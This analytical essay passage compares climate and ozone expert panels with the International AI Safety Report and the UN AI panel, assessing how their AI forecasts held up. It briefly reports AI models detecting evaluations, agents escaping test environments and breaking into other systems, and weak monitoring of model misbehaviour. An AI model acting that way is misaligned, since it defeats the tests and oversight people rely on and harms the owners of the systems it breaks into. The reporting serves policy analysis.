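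Approval did not bind a government whose leadership had changed. It still makes findings awkward to dispute while a country stays in the climate talks, because its negotiators would be challenging sentences that their own colleagues approved. The United States left the talks instead of contesting particular findings. Campaigners have also used approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits against governments. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice relied on IPCC reports in its opinion on states' climate obligations, noting that the countries before it agreed the reports were the best available science.

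The US withdrawal will probably change the approval sessions, though it is too early to say how. The United States sometimes blocked text, but at other times opposed Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters. It was also one of the IPCC's largest funders.

### A panel that governments do not edit

Governments do not negotiate the wording of the technical advice they receive under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They nominate experts and set the questions, and the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel writes the answers. The panel has committees for each main use of the chemicals, such as refrigeration, foams and solvents, and many members work for companies that made or used these chemicals.

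In its first review, in 1989, the panel judged that it was technically possible for the world to cut its use of the five main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by at least 95% by 2000. The treaty then required rich countries only to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries, which met it apart from small exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. The panel's judgement gave a specific figure and date, and was if anything too cautious. Electronics firms, for example, found that they could clean circuit boards with water or redesign the process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

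The record on substitutes is less impressive over a longer period. Manufacturers switched many refrigerators and air conditioners to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Scientists already knew this when the switch began. But the treaty dealt only with ozone, and governments did not agree to cut HFCs under it until 2016.

The Montreal panel's success shows that governments will act on a text they have not negotiated. They still bargained hard over the phase-out dates, but in a separate document, so anyone can compare what the experts thought possible in 1989 with what governments agreed to in 1990. This does not prove that the IPCC would do better without approval. Only a few companies made CFCs, whereas fossil fuels have far more defenders. The CFC substitutes also turned out to be affordable, and the experts who called a substitute feasible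 often worked for the firms that would adopt it, so their forecasts partly reflected those firms' plans.

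## What the records imply for panels that assess AI

Governments do not edit the reports of the two main international panels on AI, or those of the Montreal Protocol's technology panel. Both AI panels focus on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task. The older panel has published since 2024, so some of its statements can now be checked. It usually described AI's abilities correctly at the time of writing, but several of its statements about what AI could not do were out of date within a year or two. It also published expert forecasts of AI's mathematical ability that were much too cautious.

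### Who appoints the experts and who writes the text

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific account of AI's risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who pioneered many of the methods behind modern AI, has chaired the project from the start. The project has published an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and two full editions, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

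Thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full edition. The panel comments on drafts, as do researchers, campaign groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only" and state that the writers had full discretion over the content. The UK government started the project and still supplies much of the secretariat, but it agreed that the scientists would be independent. The 2026 edition names the same countries as the 2025 edition, minus the United States.

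The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, with no more than two sharing a nationality or employer, and the General Assembly appoints them. Candidates must declare conflicts of interest. The panel writes one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and presents it at an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution does not give governments a say over the report's wording.

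The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, after delegates had negotiated the mandate. For example, "scientific assessments" in a June draft (United Nations, 2025) became "evidence-based scientific assessments" in the final text. The consensus on the resolution had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. Their terms run until February 2029 (Minkara, 2026).

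Less than five months after that vote, the UN panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The members describe it as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

The two panels draw on some of the same people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other UN members have written for or advised the *International AI Safety Report*. A government that finds the same conclusion in both should not count it as two independent opinions. The panels have also begun to divide the work. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the UN panel.

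### How the statements have held up

Many of the checkable statements come from lists of what "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do. These lists describe the present, so later events cannot prove them wrong. But officials use them to plan, so it is fair to ask how long each statement stayed true.

| Date | Statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI cannot develop entirely novel complex ideas | Overtaken |
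| January 2025 | AI cannot independently carry out long projects, such as multi-day programming or research | Largely overtaken |
| January 2025 | If trends continue, some models will use about 100 times the training computation of 2023's largest by the end of 2026 | Nobody outside the companies can check |
| February 2026 | AI cannot solve maths problems that need novel insight | Overtaken within eight months |
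| February 2026 | Even odds that AI solves 55% of undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath test by 2027, and 75% by 2030 | Far too cautious |
| February 2026 | AI models increasingly tell tests apart from real use | Right, and the problem has grown |

The January 2025 edition was out of date before it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then released early results for o3, a model that did much better than any earlier one on hard tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front saying that one result was a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the report's risk assessment. The note was a sensible fix, but it also shows that a chair who follows the field as closely as anyone had misjudged how near the result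 was.

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems, the hardest of which can take leading mathematicians days. The best models solved under 2% when the test appeared in 2024. The UN panel reports that the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, surveyed experts for the forecasts in the table. Those forecasts covered only undergraduate-level problems, so the comparison is inexact, but a model that solves 88% of the full range has probably passed 75% on the easier part.

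AI progress soon went beyond tests. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate answers to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said the proof contained a completely new construction. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). He guided the early stages, so the Unique Games proof is probably better evidence that AI can have original ideas.

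For software, the 2026 edition based its forecast on a trend line instead of expert opinion, and the forecast has held up better. Researchers measure how long tasks would take a skilled person and record the longest ones that AI completes with a 50% success rate. Bengio and colleagues put that length at about 2.5 hours in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months, which would bring it to about 8 hours a year later. By December 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more, so progress at least kept up with the trend. AI systems also now work alone for long periods. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) describes one that found its proof on the third day of a run.

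The statement about testing was the most useful warning in the 2026 edition. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, so the test can miss a dangerous ability. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that an unreleased Anthropic model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

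The reports were also slow to identify some risks. The May 2024 report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks, and no strong evidence that it could help people make biological weapons. Eight months later, one company had raised its estimate of the biological risk from low to medium. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents, systems that act on a computer with little supervision, had escaped test environments and broken into other systems.

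All of these surprises were in the same direction, but that is weak evidence of bias, because a statement that AI cannot yet do something can only go out of date when AI improves. Some of these statements have also held up. All three reports stated that AI could not do useful robotic tasks such as housework, and in July 2026 the UN panel still listed work with physical systems as a limitation. The FrontierMath forecast is better evidence of excessive caution, because it could have been wrong in either direction.

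The projection about training computation cannot be scored because developers do not publish the figures. Outside estimates for recent undisclosed models may be wrong by a factor of five, so if the estimate is 100 times, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 500 times. Training computation has also become a poorer guide to a model's ability. GPT-5 was probably trained with less computation than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, but did better on a range of tests.

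### Which of the older weaknesses remain

The AI panels have dealt best with the problem of negotiated wording. No delegate can delete a paragraph from either report, and the UN panel is blunt in places, stating for example that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. Authors could still soften a finding to please a government or a company, and outsiders might never know, because the UN resolution does not require the panel to publish its drafts and review comments as the IPCC does.

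Control of the mandate is a greater danger for the UN panel. Its resolution excludes military uses of AI, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons however important they become. The Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, soon after the first comprehensive report is due. Three-year terms give the panel's members more protection than the biodiversity convention's experts had, since that group dissolved after each report. But the resolution provides support only "within existing resources" and invites donations, so governments could weaken the panel by not donating. No treaty or resolution limits the subjects the *International AI Safety Report* can cover, but nothing protects the report if Britain loses interest.

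Starting late is less of a problem for the AI panels than it was for the WHO's genome-editing committee. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* a year after ChatGPT's release, before there was strong evidence for several of the risks it covers, and received an interim version in six months. Both panels are also meant to continue, so they should already be in place if a scandal occurs. But they are late in another respect, because leading companies have already begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds. According to the UN panel, the companies set those thresholds themselves, without outside checks.

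Outdated inputs are a much smaller problem than at the older bodies, but they remain a problem. The 2026 edition used evidence published up to two months before its release, whereas the newest research in the next IPBES global assessment will be about eighteen months old. The trends the edition reports can still be out of date. The UN panel's figures show that the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, not every seven. The rate had therefore changed more than a year before the 2026 edition appeared, though researchers presumably needed more results to detect the change.

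That difference would matter a great deal by 2030. Starting from 2.5 hours at the end of 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives tasks of about 290 hours by the end of 2029, or seven working weeks. A doubling time of 4.6 months gives about 3,500 hours, or more than a year and a half of work. The forecast therefore depends on the assumed doubling time, much as forecasts of solar costs depend on the assumed learning rate. Bengio and colleagues stated the condition ("if this trend continues"), which the modellers of solar costs rarely did. The UN panel did better still by giving a range of four to seven months.

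A second assumption is about how much AI will speed up its own development. In a pilot study cited in the 2026 edition, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that the next few years would compress six years of past progress into two. Superforecasters, generalists with good forecasting records, gave 8%. If AI speeds up AI research that much, every trend line in the reports will be too low.

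Both panels discuss the evidence for each risk they list, but they do not rank the risks. The 2026 edition warns that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. The January 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed about loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Some thought it implausible within several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so serious. This describes the disagreement honestly, but it does not help a finance ministry decide how much to spend on each risk.

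### How far the comparison holds

AI panels have months to prepare a report, while older bodies had years. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a short update published that October (Bengio, 2025), says that significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks. This pace makes the panels' work harder but easier to check. It took almost three decades to show that the IPCC's 1990 warming projection was good, but only three months to show that the FrontierMath forecast was poor. A panel that made twenty forecasts a year, each with a target date, would have a meaningful record before its members' terms ended.

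The lack of public data is a more serious difference. Anyone can look up the temperature or the price of a solar panel, but AI developers hold most of the information about their own models. The UN panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. The panel's own mandate covers only existing research. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. A panel that reads only published work will therefore describe an earlier generation of AI than the one companies already use internally. The Montreal Protocol's panel partly avoided this problem because many of its members worked for the firms that would adopt the new chemicals and knew those firms' plans.

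AI research also has no equivalent of the physics behind climate models. Its nearest substitute is the "scaling law", the observed pattern that an AI model's error at tasks such as predicting the next word falls predictably as developers use more computation and data. These laws have held over increases of a million times or more. They resemble the learning curves for solar power, which worked well although no one could prove that they would continue. Researchers cannot tell from scaling laws when a model will be able to design a virus or run a business, and some abilities have appeared suddenly.

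Without a settled theory, forecasts depend heavily on whom a panel asks. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert did not expect AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical job until 2050. The milestones differ, but not enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years. An IPCC report can give a central estimate because most climate scientists roughly agree on one, but AI researchers do not.

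### The case for an "IPCC for AI"

People who want an "IPCC for AI" are mostly thinking of the IPCC's authority. Few governments can test an advanced model or employ people who could interpret the results. According to the UN panel, 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions about AI governance. Without a common assessment, these countries would have to rely on accounts from AI companies or from the United States and China, whose companies build almost all the leading models. The IPCC's record suggests that approved findings can also be useful years later, for example in court.

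The strongest objection is that the IPCC's authority comes from line-by-line approval, which is slow and seems to give governments the most influence where the science is uncertain. The science is uncertain on most of what a ministry wants to know about future AI. Critics could add that a consensus text hides dissent. The 2024 interim report had a section for differing views, but neither full edition has one.

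The UN's AI panel has a worldwide membership like the IPCC's, but the UN has in effect rejected the IPCC's procedure. That seems right, though it does not ensure that governments will use the panel's findings. The Montreal Protocol's panel also wrote its own text, but it advised governments that were about to set phase-out dates under a binding treaty. The AI panel reports to a two-day Global Dialogue, which mainly produces a summary by its co-chairs, and no government has to decide anything in response.

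American opposition makes this worse. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of the 107 notable models of 2025, and the country has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. Two Americans sit on the panel, but they do not represent their government. If the US government ignores the findings, the panel can still help countries that buy AI but will have little influence over those that build it.

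### Forecasts, scoring, updates and access

The most direct improvement would be to publish dated forecasts with probabilities. The 2026 edition made a start with its FrontierMath forecast, but the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, which it also included, have no probabilities. Publishing only the score that experts thought AI was as likely as not to reach wastes a good survey, because a 50% forecast earns the same Brier score whatever happens. It would be better to publish the chance of each outcome by each year. If a score passed 75% by the end of 2026, a panel that had given this a 5% chance would have a penalty of 0.90, while one that had said 40% would have a penalty of 0.36.

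There are good objections to panels putting numbers on their forecasts. Officials may treat the numbers as more certain than they are, and the experts' record on FrontierMath gives little reason for confidence. But leaving numbers out has a drawback too. Bengio and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and a year later they judged events largely consistent with the rapid paths in the earlier edition. That was true, but a prediction that covers every possible speed could not have failed. Numerical forecasts, even poor ones, would at least have shown governments how far to discount the next ones.

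Panels also need to choose their forecast questions carefully. A test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and FrontierMath is close to that point. Forecasts about events, such as the first cyberattack on a power grid that an AI agent carries out without human help, would stay informative for longer. They would also be closer to what governments worry about, though harder to define.

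Publishing scores for past forecasts would require almost no extra resources. Each annual report could open with a table of the previous year's forecasts and statements about what AI cannot do, marked right, wrong or undecided by someone outside the writing team. To guard against hindsight bias, the writers would need to set the marking rules when they make each statement. Authors who expect a public mark may write more vaguely, but an editor could prevent some of this by requiring a minimum number of dated forecasts in each edition. Neither panel has published a systematic score.

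The *International AI Safety Report* has issued short updates since October 2025, and the UN panel may publish briefs on single subjects. Updates shorten the delay between a discovery and its appearance in a report, and they help governments that have no staff to follow the news, but they do little to improve forecasts. An update in May 2026 could have reported the 88% score on FrontierMath, but only a better forecast in February would have warned anyone to expect it. Frequent updates also leave less time for outside review, which the biodiversity convention's experts went without in 2024.

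Access to unreleased models would address the largest gap in the evidence. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, shows what such access can add. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour to be low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A panel limited to published documents would not have seen those examples.

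Neither panel could easily do such work itself. The UN panel has 40 part-time members from dozens of countries, and companies would be reluctant to share their most valuable secrets with them. The United States would probably object as well. National bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already tests models before release, could more realistically publish enough of their results for the panels to assess. That would keep within the UN panel's mandate to review existing research. But companies would still decide which models to hand over, and when, unless a law required them to provide access.
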